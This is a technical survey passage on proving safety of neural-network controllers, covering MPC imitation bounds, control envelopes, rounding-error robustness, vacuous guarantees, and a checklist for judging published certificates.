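The network has three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Alsmeier and colleagues keep its Lipschitz constant below 3.5 by multiplying the norms of its layers after every training step and scaling all the weights down if the product is too large. They tested the network and the MPC from 100 starting states for 160 steps each, and neither violated a constraint. The network took 0.59 milliseconds per action on average, compared with 20.7 for the MPC.

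The tolerance is 58 times the largest deviation in those simulations. Nearly all of it allows for error between samples. The formula gives a bound of 0.041 even with the network's actual error of 0.0014 at the samples.

A tolerance of 0.005 would cut the network's share of the tightening by a factor of ten, but the samples would have to be about 11 times closer together. In four dimensions, that means about 95 billion samples. At 20.7 milliseconds per MPC solution, one processor core would need more than 60 years to compute them, compared with 37 hours for the existing data. The designer can either give up permitted states or compute more samples, and with several state variables the computing time soon becomes the bigger drawback.

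### How a long plan uses up the safe set

A second example, a drone that moves only vertically, shows how much the tightening can shrink the set of permitted states. The drone's altitude may vary over 60 metres and its speed over 50 metres per second. Its thrust ranges from −30 to 30 newtons, with a tolerance of 3 newtons. The plans cover 30 steps of 0.05 seconds, and L_x is 1.05. By the last tightened step, W_n has a radius of 9.41, which removes about 31% of the altitude range and 37% of the speed range. At 46 steps, or 2.3 seconds ahead, the tightening would remove the entire speed range. Alsmeier and colleagues chose 30 steps as a compromise between looking further ahead and keeping enough permitted states.

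Much of this loss comes from using one radius for both variables. A thrust error of 3 newtons changes the speed of this one-kilogram drone by 0.15 metres per second in each step. After 29 steps, including noise, the speed can be off by at most 4.4 metres per second and the altitude by at most 3.1 metres. Tightening each variable's range by its own maximum error would remove about 10% of the altitude range and 18% of the speed range.

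The rest of the loss comes from leaving out feedback. The MPC corrects errors by replanning at every step, but W_n allows for errors as though each plan would run to its end uncorrected. For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w with ε = 0.05, an uncorrected error can reach 1.12 after five steps, more than the distance from the centre of the safe set to its edge. In a tube with the feedback −0.7x, the error never exceeds 0.3. Alsmeier and colleagues mention this remedy but point out that the designer must also prove that the feedback makes the errors contract.

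### What the covering argument takes for granted

The bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is rigorous, but the MPC's constant of 3.15 is an estimate from finite differences at 10,000 states and may be too low. The network's error at the samples is 0.0014, below the permitted 0.01, so the tolerance of 0.05 still holds if the MPC's true constant is as high as 4.59. Alsmeier and colleagues also estimated the reactor's Lipschitz constants numerically and approximated the invariant set on a grid of 194,481 points.

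The other premise concerns places where the MPC's action is not smooth. An optimal plan usually touches some constraints, and at a state where the plan touches different ones, the action follows a different formula. If two formulas meet in a kink, a bound on the slope still holds across the border. But the action of a nonlinear MPC can also jump, for instance where the optimal path around an obstacle switches from right to left, and a sample on one side of the jump gives no information about the action on the other side.

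The theorem therefore requires every state to have a sample within δ in the same smooth region. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that dense coverage doesn't ensure this, because the regions can have any shape. A region may be thin enough to fall between the samples.

The training result rules out large jumps between neighbouring samples. On a cubic grid in four dimensions with this δ, neighbours are 0.006 apart. The network's action changes by at most 0.021 over that distance and matches the MPC's to within 0.0014 at both samples, so the MPC's two actions differ by at most 0.024. The experiment does not rule out a thin region between samples where the MPC's action differs by more.

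The earlier pendulum paper by Alsmeier and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the MPC had a finite Lipschitz constant everywhere. The new theorem drops that assumption but requires random noise with a continuous distribution to act on the plant. The chance that the state lands exactly on a border between regions is then zero, so the guarantee holds with probability one.

### Ten state variables

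The covering argument is practical only for small plants because the number of samples it needs grows too quickly with the number of state variables. In *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate a robust MPC for a simulated quadcopter with ten state variables. Their 9.6 million samples are equivalent to a grid with about five points along each axis. Matching the density of the four-variable reactor's grid, about 66 points per axis, would require more than 10¹⁸ samples. When the network flew the quadcopter unchecked, 84.8% of runs were safe. The same method kept a reactor with two state variables safe in 99.9% of runs.

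Hose and colleagues argue that a small uniform bound on the deviation is hard to achieve for large systems, and they check the network's output during operation instead. Their network produces a whole plan of ten inputs, which the machine simulates with the model. If the plan satisfies the constraints and its objective value is no higher than that of what is left of the previous plan, the machine applies its first input. Otherwise it continues with the previous plan and adds an action from the terminal controller at the end. For the quadcopter, running the network and the simulation takes about 0.2 milliseconds in total.

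With this check, every run was safe, and the quadcopter fell back on its previous plan in about 8% of steps. The engineer needs no deviation bound, but the machine has to run the model and the checking program as well as the network. The proof also assumes that the plant follows the model exactly, so wind or a wrong mass could invalidate it.

### Permitting a set of actions at each state

A single ε treats all errors of the same size alike, including those at states far from danger and those that push the plant towards safety. A control envelope instead specifies which actions the controller may take at each state. *CESAR* (2023), which presents a method for computing envelopes automatically, gives the example of a train that must stop before a certain point. The train may always brake, but it may accelerate only when enough distance remains.

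As with the decision tree that could take either of two actions, the network is safe if, at every state in an invariant set, it picks a permitted action and every permitted action keeps the plant in the set.

For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w and the safe set |x| ≤ 1, the permitted actions are those with |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.9. At x = 1, they range from −2.1 to −0.3. The network u = −1.2x failed the earlier test against the surrogate u = −0.7x, but it passes the envelope test because its action is always at the midpoint of the permitted range.

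Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, developed a method called VerSAILLE for checking a network against an envelope:

1. An engineer proves the envelope safe in differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for programs that interact with continuously moving systems. The proof supplies an invariant set and has no time limit.
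2. A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that is true for exactly those pairs of state and action that it permits.
3. A network verifier searches the invariant set for a state where the network's action makes the formula false. If there is none, the envelope's proof also covers the network.

The verifier analyses only one pass through the network, as it does when it bounds a deviation. The proof in the first step already covers the plant's motion, including between control decisions.

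### Cruise control and collision avoidance

The running example in the VerSAILLE paper is a car closing in on another car that travels at constant speed. The controller chooses a new acceleration at least every 0.1 seconds, and full braking is 100 in the example's units. A car with closing speed c needs a distance of c²/200 to stop closing, so the invariant set contains the states where the gap is at least that long. The controller may always brake fully. It may choose any other acceleration if, after 0.1 seconds, the gap will still exceed the braking distance at the new closing speed.

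At a closing speed of 100, the braking distance is 50. With a gap of 65, the car may hold its speed for one interval, because the gap will then be 55, which is still more than the braking distance. With a gap of 55, it must decelerate at about 49 or more.

Teuber and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons to control the car. About 3% of its inputs led to forbidden actions, and some of these caused crashes in simulation. The tool lists every region where the network fails, so they could retrain it with about 13% of the runs starting in those regions. After two rounds, the network passed everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 with low relative speeds, where an emergency brake can take over.

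Verifying the retrained network took 124 seconds. Of the four tools tested that follow the closed loop through time, only NNV proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to show that the car was safe for 0.1 seconds from 0.009% of the states.

The braking distance depends on the square of the speed, but fast network verifiers accept only linear conditions. The VerSAILLE tool therefore encloses each curved condition between linear ones, which can produce false alarms. It then checks each alarm exactly, which is feasible because a ReLU network is linear on a small enough region, so the exact problem involves only the network's few inputs.

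Teuber and colleagues ran a harder test on aircraft collision avoidance, where networks with 270 neurons advise pilots to climb or descend. They checked eight networks against an envelope that other researchers had already proved safe, assuming the other aircraft flew level. Two passed, one of them only because the exact step ruled out false alarms, and six failed. In one failure, the network reversed its advice to climb, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. When the other aircraft could also climb or descend, a partial search found failures even for the two networks that had passed.

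### An envelope with no room for error

Some envelopes permit only one action at certain states. In the cruise-control example, a car with a gap of 50 and a closing speed of 100 must brake at 100, its maximum. If it brakes at 99.9, the gap at the next decision will be slightly shorter than the braking distance, and even full braking from then on can't prevent a collision. A network that brakes any less than fully in this state is therefore unsafe.

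Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, discovered this flaw while studying rounding errors. Safety proofs usually treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but a chip rounds the result of almost every operation. The exact network is therefore the surrogate, the version on the chip is the network that needs the safety proof, and the rounding error is the deviation between them.

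Robustness can be described as a game in which one player picks an action the envelope permits and the other alters it by up to δ. The envelope passes the test if, at every state in the invariant set, the first player has an action that remains permitted after any such alteration. The full definition also allows for sensor errors. If some state has no such action, no network can pass the check under perturbation, so an engineer can test the envelope first to find out whether retraining could help.

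The simplest example is a robot that drives towards a wall and may choose any forward speed that won't bring it to the wall before the next decision. At the wall, the only permitted speed is zero, and the slightest forward error causes a crash. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because small errors can keep adding up. Letting the robot reverse solves the problem, and the revised envelope is robust to speed errors of up to half the maximum speed.

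Teuber and colleagues revised the cruise-control envelope so that it no longer relies on exact full braking, and they proved the new version safe and robust. Such a change need not increase the required gap much. If a designer plans on a braking force of 99 where the brakes can deliver 100, the required gap at a closing speed of 100 rises from 50 to 50.5. The network passed the revised check with a tolerance of 1.0. This check took 9.3 minutes, compared with two minutes for the one that assumed no errors.

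A second cruise controller chooses among full braking, constant speed and full acceleration. Rounding can change its choice when two actions have nearly equal scores, so the proof must show that both are permitted in those cases. The proof succeeded with a tolerance of 0.01 on the scores.

Once the tolerance was set, a tool called Daisy assigned each variable just enough bits on the chip to keep the total rounding error within it. The robot's controller had a tolerance of 0.25, far above the rounding error of about 0.000005 in a 32-bit version, so Daisy could reduce it to at most 17 bits. Its running time fell from 68 clock cycles to 30. The cruise-control network needed a mixture of 31 and 32 bits even with its tolerance of 1.0, and it ran no faster than before.

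## When the bound is too loose to prove anything

The robot's controller had a tolerance about 50,000 times its rounding error. A network usually differs from a much simpler surrogate by far more than a rounding error, and often by more than the surrogate's proof allows. The theorems may still give a correct guarantee, but it can be vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out. Vacuous guarantees take three forms: an empty certified set, a probability bound above one, and a horizon too short for the task.

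### Correct statements that rule nothing out

If the certified set is empty, "every run that starts in this set stays safe" is vacuously true, because no runs start there. Engineers who verify hardware know this problem well. In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) give the example of a rule that every request must eventually get an acknowledgement, which any system that never makes a request satisfies. They cite IBM researchers who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. Commercial model checkers now check for vacuous passes as a standard step, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026).

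An upper bound of 4.2 on a collision probability is correct because no probability exceeds one, so it holds even for a system that always crashes.

A proof over a short horizon rules out early failures, but perhaps not all the failures that matter for the task. The six high-scoring cart-pole trees that König and colleagues checked over ten steps all passed, yet two have known failures before step 200. Ten steps of cart-pole last a fifth of a second. A controller that ignored the state and alternated between pushing left and right would pass the same check. From the worst permitted start, the pole would tilt by about 0.11 radians in ten steps, which is within the limit of 0.209, but it would exceed that limit at around step 20. Some tube bounds cause the same problem because they grow geometrically and may outgrow the safe set after a few steps.

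### A collision probability of at most 4.2

Farooq and Iqbal's drone team is a clear example of a probability bound above one. Five drones have 200 steps to capture three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. Each drone's network receives local observations and messages from its neighbours, then chooses to stay or to move in one of four directions. The surrogate trees match 97.9% of the networks' decisions when they use hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, but only 78.2% when they use the raw observations. When checked with the model checker PRISM, the trees satisfied 16 of 18 requirements, including all five safety requirements. Their verified collision probability is 0.3%, against a limit of 1%.

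To transfer the collision result to the networks, Farooq and Iqbal state the bound

p_network ≤ p_tree + Hε,

where H is the number of steps and ε is the share of decisions on which the tree and the network disagree.

The bound follows from comparing two copies of the same run, one under the network and one under the tree. The simulated world has no randomness after the start, so the copies remain identical until the controllers first disagree. If they never disagree, the network's run has a collision only if the tree's run does. Therefore

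P(network collides) ≤ P(tree collides) + P(the controllers disagree at some step).

By the union bound, the probability that the network and the surrogate disagree at least once in a run is at most the sum of the probabilities that they disagree at each step. If a run has H steps and ε is the average rate of disagreement over the steps of the network's runs, that sum is Hε. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) uses the same argument to reuse a certificate for a new controller, and caps the sum at one.

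With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the bound Hε is 4.2, which Farooq and Iqbal call vacuous. Hε is still the expected number of disagreements per drone in a full-length run.

The bound is loose mostly because it counts every run with a disagreement as a collision. A more careful count of disagreements wouldn't make the bound useful, since even if they occurred independently, the chance of at least one in 200 steps would still be 98.6%.

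The bound should also be multiplied by the number of drones. A run flown by the networks stays identical to one flown by the trees only while every drone's network agrees with its tree, and the 97.9% agreement rate is for individual drones. For N drones the bound is therefore NHε, which is 21 for this team. Without the factor N, the bound can be too low. Suppose the trees never collide, each network disagrees with its tree once in a million decisions, independently of the others, and every disagreement causes a collision. A team of five drones then has a collision in about 0.1% of 200-step runs, but Hε is only 0.02%. The published formula is right for a team only if ε is the probability that at least one drone disagrees with its tree at a given step.

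### What the 1% limit would require

The trees' collision probability of 0.3% leaves 0.7 percentage points for disagreements. Dividing this remainder by the number of decisions gives the highest disagreement rate the bound allows.

| | Counting one drone | Counting all five |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement term at 97.9% fidelity | 4.2 | 21 |
| Highest tolerable disagreement rate | 0.0035% | 0.0007% |
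| Samples without a disagreement needed for 95% confidence | 86,000 | 428,000 |

The actual disagreement rate of 2.1% is 600 times the limit for one drone. Increasing the tree's depth from 15 to 20 more than doubled the number of internal nodes, from about 1,800 to 4,200, but reduced disagreement only to 1.7%.

The test set is also too small. Farooq and Iqbal measured fidelity on 20,000 held-out decisions. Even if the tree had matched every one, they could have concluded with 95% confidence only that the disagreement rate was below about 0.015%. The bound on the collision probability would then be 3.3%, even counting only one drone.

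Simulating the networks directly takes much less data. If 299 random runs contain no collision, an engineer can be 95% confident that the collision probability is below 1%.

### The evidence from simulation

Farooq and Iqbal's bound is vacuous, so they rely on simulations of the networks to argue that the trees' properties transfer. They ran 10,000 episodes with five random seeds.

| Property | Verified for the trees | Simulated with the networks |
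|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones keep the minimum separation | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Drones capture at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Drones capture all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones coordinate a capture | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The networks did slightly better on every property in the table. A team averaged up to 21 disagreements per run, but only 0.2% of runs had a collision, or roughly one collision per 10,000 disagreements. Similarly, removing the random mistakes at the trees' leaves from the verified model lowered its collision probability only from 0.3% to 0.25%.

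Farooq and Iqbal attribute the close match on safety to where the disagreements occur. About 68% occur in crowded areas, where a drone has at least three neighbours in communication range, but only 7% occur within two cells of another drone. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fix the bound. Counting only the 7% would still give a bound of 0.29 for one drone and 1.47 for the team. Ignoring the other disagreements would also be invalid, because a disagreement far from other drones can put a drone on a route that later leads to a collision.

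The simulations are good evidence that the networks rarely collide from the random starting positions tested, but this evidence doesn't depend on the trees. An engineer could use the trees to study other starting positions, such as tight clusters, and Farooq and Iqbal's tool supports this. But the trees' measured fidelity to the networks might not hold there, so the networks would need new simulations as well.

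### An error allowance larger than the limit

The 0.3% figure for the trees is an estimate. PRISM can't analyse all five drones together, so Farooq and Iqbal analyse each pair separately and model the other drones as random processes fitted to 1,000 simulated runs. They then add up the pairs' collision probabilities. For seven drones, the 21 pairs give a total of 0.41%, close to the 0.38% in simulations.

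They put the calibration error at no more than 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points in total, and state that the result stays well below the 1% limit. This is a mistake, because the error bound alone exceeds the limit, and adding it to the estimate gives 2.09%. Even for five drones, with ten pairs, the total would be 1.1%.

The 0.08-point allowance is not a reliable worst case either. It comes from a test in which halving the calibration data changed the team's collision probability by that amount. Applying it to every pair may be far too pessimistic, but one test can't establish an upper limit.

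Farooq and Iqbal propose a more rigorous version that replaces each fitted probability with a 99% confidence interval and has the model checker use the worst value in it. They expect the collision bound to rise to about 0.8%, based on intervals 0.03 to 0.05 wide. Those widths look too small. The median situation in their calibration data has 87 samples, for which their chosen formula gives an interval at least 0.059 wide. For an action that a drone takes half the time, the width is nearly 0.3, so the real bound could well exceed 1%.

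### An empty set and a better surrogate

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2020) encountered an empty certified set in *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* and worked around it. Their system saves energy by switching between controllers, and stays safe by using each controller only inside that controller's robust invariant set. They compute these sets with Bernstein polynomials, a method *Cocktail* later reused.

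The plant is again the Van der Pol oscillator. The table shows the results for one of the two networks, with control inputs rescaled to between −1 and 1.

| Surrogate | Error bound | Invariant set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One polynomial, degree 3 | 0.27 | Empty | – |
| One polynomial, degree 5 | 0.169 | – | – |
| One polynomial, degree 7 | 0.163 | Small | 41 hours |
| Three polynomials, degree 3 | 0.102 | Larger | About 2 hours |

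In the study's formula, the error is added to the disturbance, so the degree-3 polynomial raises the disturbance bound from 0.05 to 0.32. The solver found no set that the plant would stay in under disturbances that large. Raising the degree helped at first, but going from 5 to 7 reduced the error by only 0.006. Dividing the state space into three boxes, each with its own degree-3 polynomial, worked better and took a twentieth as long as using degree 7.

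The network and the plant were the same in every row, so the empty set came from the surrogate and the solver. The degree-3 surrogate may still have an invariant set, because the solver searches only for sets that it can describe with a polynomial. The paper warns that both steps become difficult with many state variables, because polynomials fit high-dimensional networks poorly and the invariant set takes much longer to compute.

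### Where the slack comes from

A loose guarantee usually has one or more of five causes. Each has a remedy, at a cost.

| Cause | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One ε for all states | Separate bounds for separate regions | The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of state variables |
| Ignoring the deviation's direction | The exact set of possible deviations | More bounds to compute and more complicated sets to verify |
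| Multiplying layer norms | Better Lipschitz bounds, or a Lipschitz penalty in training | Computing time, or a new network |
| Losing cancellation | Analysing the interacting parts together | A harder verification problem |
| Assuming a hostile error at every step | Feedback that contracts more strongly | Larger control inputs, and often a new network |

A safety proof can fail because it uses one deviation bound ε for all states. In the example x⁺ = 0.5x + e + w, with |e| ≤ ε, |w| ≤ 0.1 and the safe set |x| ≤ 1, ε can be at most 0.4. The plant can tolerate a deviation of 0.9 − 0.5|x| at state x, which is 0.4 at the edge of the safe set but 0.9 at the centre. Suppose a network deviates by up to 0.7 where |x| ≤ 0.3 and by up to 0.3 elsewhere. The proof succeeds with a separate bound for each region, but fails with a single bound because that bound would have to be 0.7.

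Splitting every region equally is usually wasteful. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) found that splitting the regions that caused the most error reduced it faster than a uniform grid did. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) also chooses when to split, waiting until the bounds along a trajectory start to grow rapidly. Both methods analyse the network's closed loop directly, but an engineer could choose regions for a surrogate in the same way.

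The same idea works inside a network. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) converts networks into polynomials so that they can run on encrypted data. Giving each neuron its own polynomial, instead of using one for a whole layer, reduced the error by a factor of at least 4.7.

A bound on the deviation's size can be too loose because it ignores direction. The network −1.2x failed the test against the surrogate −0.7x even though its deviation always points towards the centre. Splitting the safe set at zero and recording the deviation's sign on each half fixes this. For x between 0 and 1, the deviation lies between −0.5 and 0, so the next state lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The other half is symmetric, so the proof succeeds. The engineer has to compute an upper and a lower bound for each region instead of one bound on the size.

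**Multiplying layer norms.** Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, cite earlier measurements in which the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants was too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰. In their example, one ReLU neuron outputs max(0, 1000x) and the next multiplies this by −1000 before applying its own ReLU. The product is a million, but the true constant is zero because the final output is always zero.

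Rescaling the weights is an easy way to remove part of the excess. Doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged but can change the layers' norms, so an engineer can search for the scaling that gives the smallest product. In the earlier two-layer example, rescaling lowers the product from 100 to 1, which is the true constant. On a three-layer network for recognising digits, Kuang and colleagues reduced the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A semidefinite method reached 17.88 but took almost five minutes.

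A penalty on steepness during training goes further, because it changes the network itself. In *Cocktail*, Wang and colleagues tested this on the oscillator and on a system with three state variables. The penalty lowered the network's Lipschitz bound from 12.1 to 7.1. The verifier completed 15 steps within minutes, but it crashed with a memory error after 12 steps on the network trained without the penalty. The penalty had little effect on safety in simulation. On cart-pole, for example, the share of safe runs fell from 99% to 98.6%. The resulting proof covers only the retrained network, so this method doesn't help an engineer who must certify an existing one.

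**Losing cancellation.** Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, show that this error alone can leave the certified set empty. Their plant is

ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u,

and the controller is u = −3x₁ − 3x₂. The plant is stable even without control, and the controller makes it settle faster.

Suppose an engineer looks for an invariant box, |x₁| ≤ a and |x₂| ≤ b, but keeps only the range of the controller's outputs over that box. At the state (0, b) the controller would output −3b, but the range also includes +3b, its output at (0, −b). With that input, ẋ₂ = −2b + 3b = b > 0, so the plant would leave the box. The same happens for a box of any size.

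If the engineer instead computes the controller's range separately on each edge of the box, the proof works whenever a/b is between 0.5 and 1.25. Using the controller's exact formula raises the upper limit to 2.5. The more precise methods need more information about the controller, but Jafarpour and colleagues keep the computation manageable by using linear bounds on the network. They tested this on systems with up to 200 state variables.

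Cancellation can also be lost when an engineer computes the deviation itself. In an example from *NeuroDiff* (2020), bounding two similar networks separately and subtracting the results puts their difference between −21.83 and 21.12, while the layer-by-layer method of Paulsen and colleagues puts it between −3.11 and 2.56.

**The bound assumes a worst-case error at every step.** In the loop x⁺ = 0.5x + e, a deviation of ε in the same direction at every step pushes the state out to 2ε. If the deviation varied randomly and independently between −ε and ε, the state's standard deviation would be only 0.67ε. The 2020 oscillator study found a similar gap in practice, since every test run remained safe even when the random disturbance was doubled beyond what the proof allowed.

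An engineer can't simply assume that deviations are random, because the network's deviation from the surrogate depends on the state. A plant that settles near one state may therefore get almost the same error at every step.

Stronger feedback limits how much errors grow. If the loop contracts by a factor λ per step, a constant error grows by a factor of at most 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 for λ = 0.9 but 2 for λ = 0.5. But choosing a surrogate with a smaller λ may not help if the network stays the same, because the deviation may grow as much as the tolerance. For the network −0.7x, the tolerance exceeds the deviation by 0.4 whether the surrogate is −0.7x or −1.2x. To widen that gap, the engineer would have to retrain the network to correct errors more strongly too.

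### Checking a published guarantee

A reader can detect most vacuous or fragile guarantees with a few questions:

1. **Which starting states does it cover?** The certified set should contain the states where the system will actually start. A picture of the set, or its share of the safe region, is more informative than the word "verified".
2. **How long does it last?** Convert the number of steps to seconds, then ask whether a controller that ignores the state would also pass.
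3. **Would a bad network pass?** Hardware engineers test for vacuity by replacing part of a specification and checking whether the verdict can change, as Gurfinkel and Chechik describe. The equivalent here is to replace the network with one that always outputs zero. If the proof still succeeds, the plant is safe without the network's help, and the result says little about how well the network imitates the surrogate.
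4. **Does a probability bound improve on direct simulation?** If a few hundred runs of the network would support a stronger claim, the surrogate must offer some other benefit.
5. **Does the deviation bound hold everywhere it needs to?** Errors and Lipschitz constants measured at samples can be too low. Kern and colleagues showed the danger with polynomial networks whose designers had estimated each neuron's range from samples. Small changes to ordinary images pushed neurons outside those ranges and ruined up to 47% of the outputs.
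6. **Does the proof account for every source of error?** With several controllers, the bound must cover all of them. If the verifier analysed a simplified model of the surrogate, the difference between the two needs its own bound.
7. **How does the certified deviation compare with the largest one observed?** A large ratio, such as the factor of 58 for the four-variable reactor, doesn't invalidate a proof. It suggests that a better bound could certify more states or allow a smaller margin.
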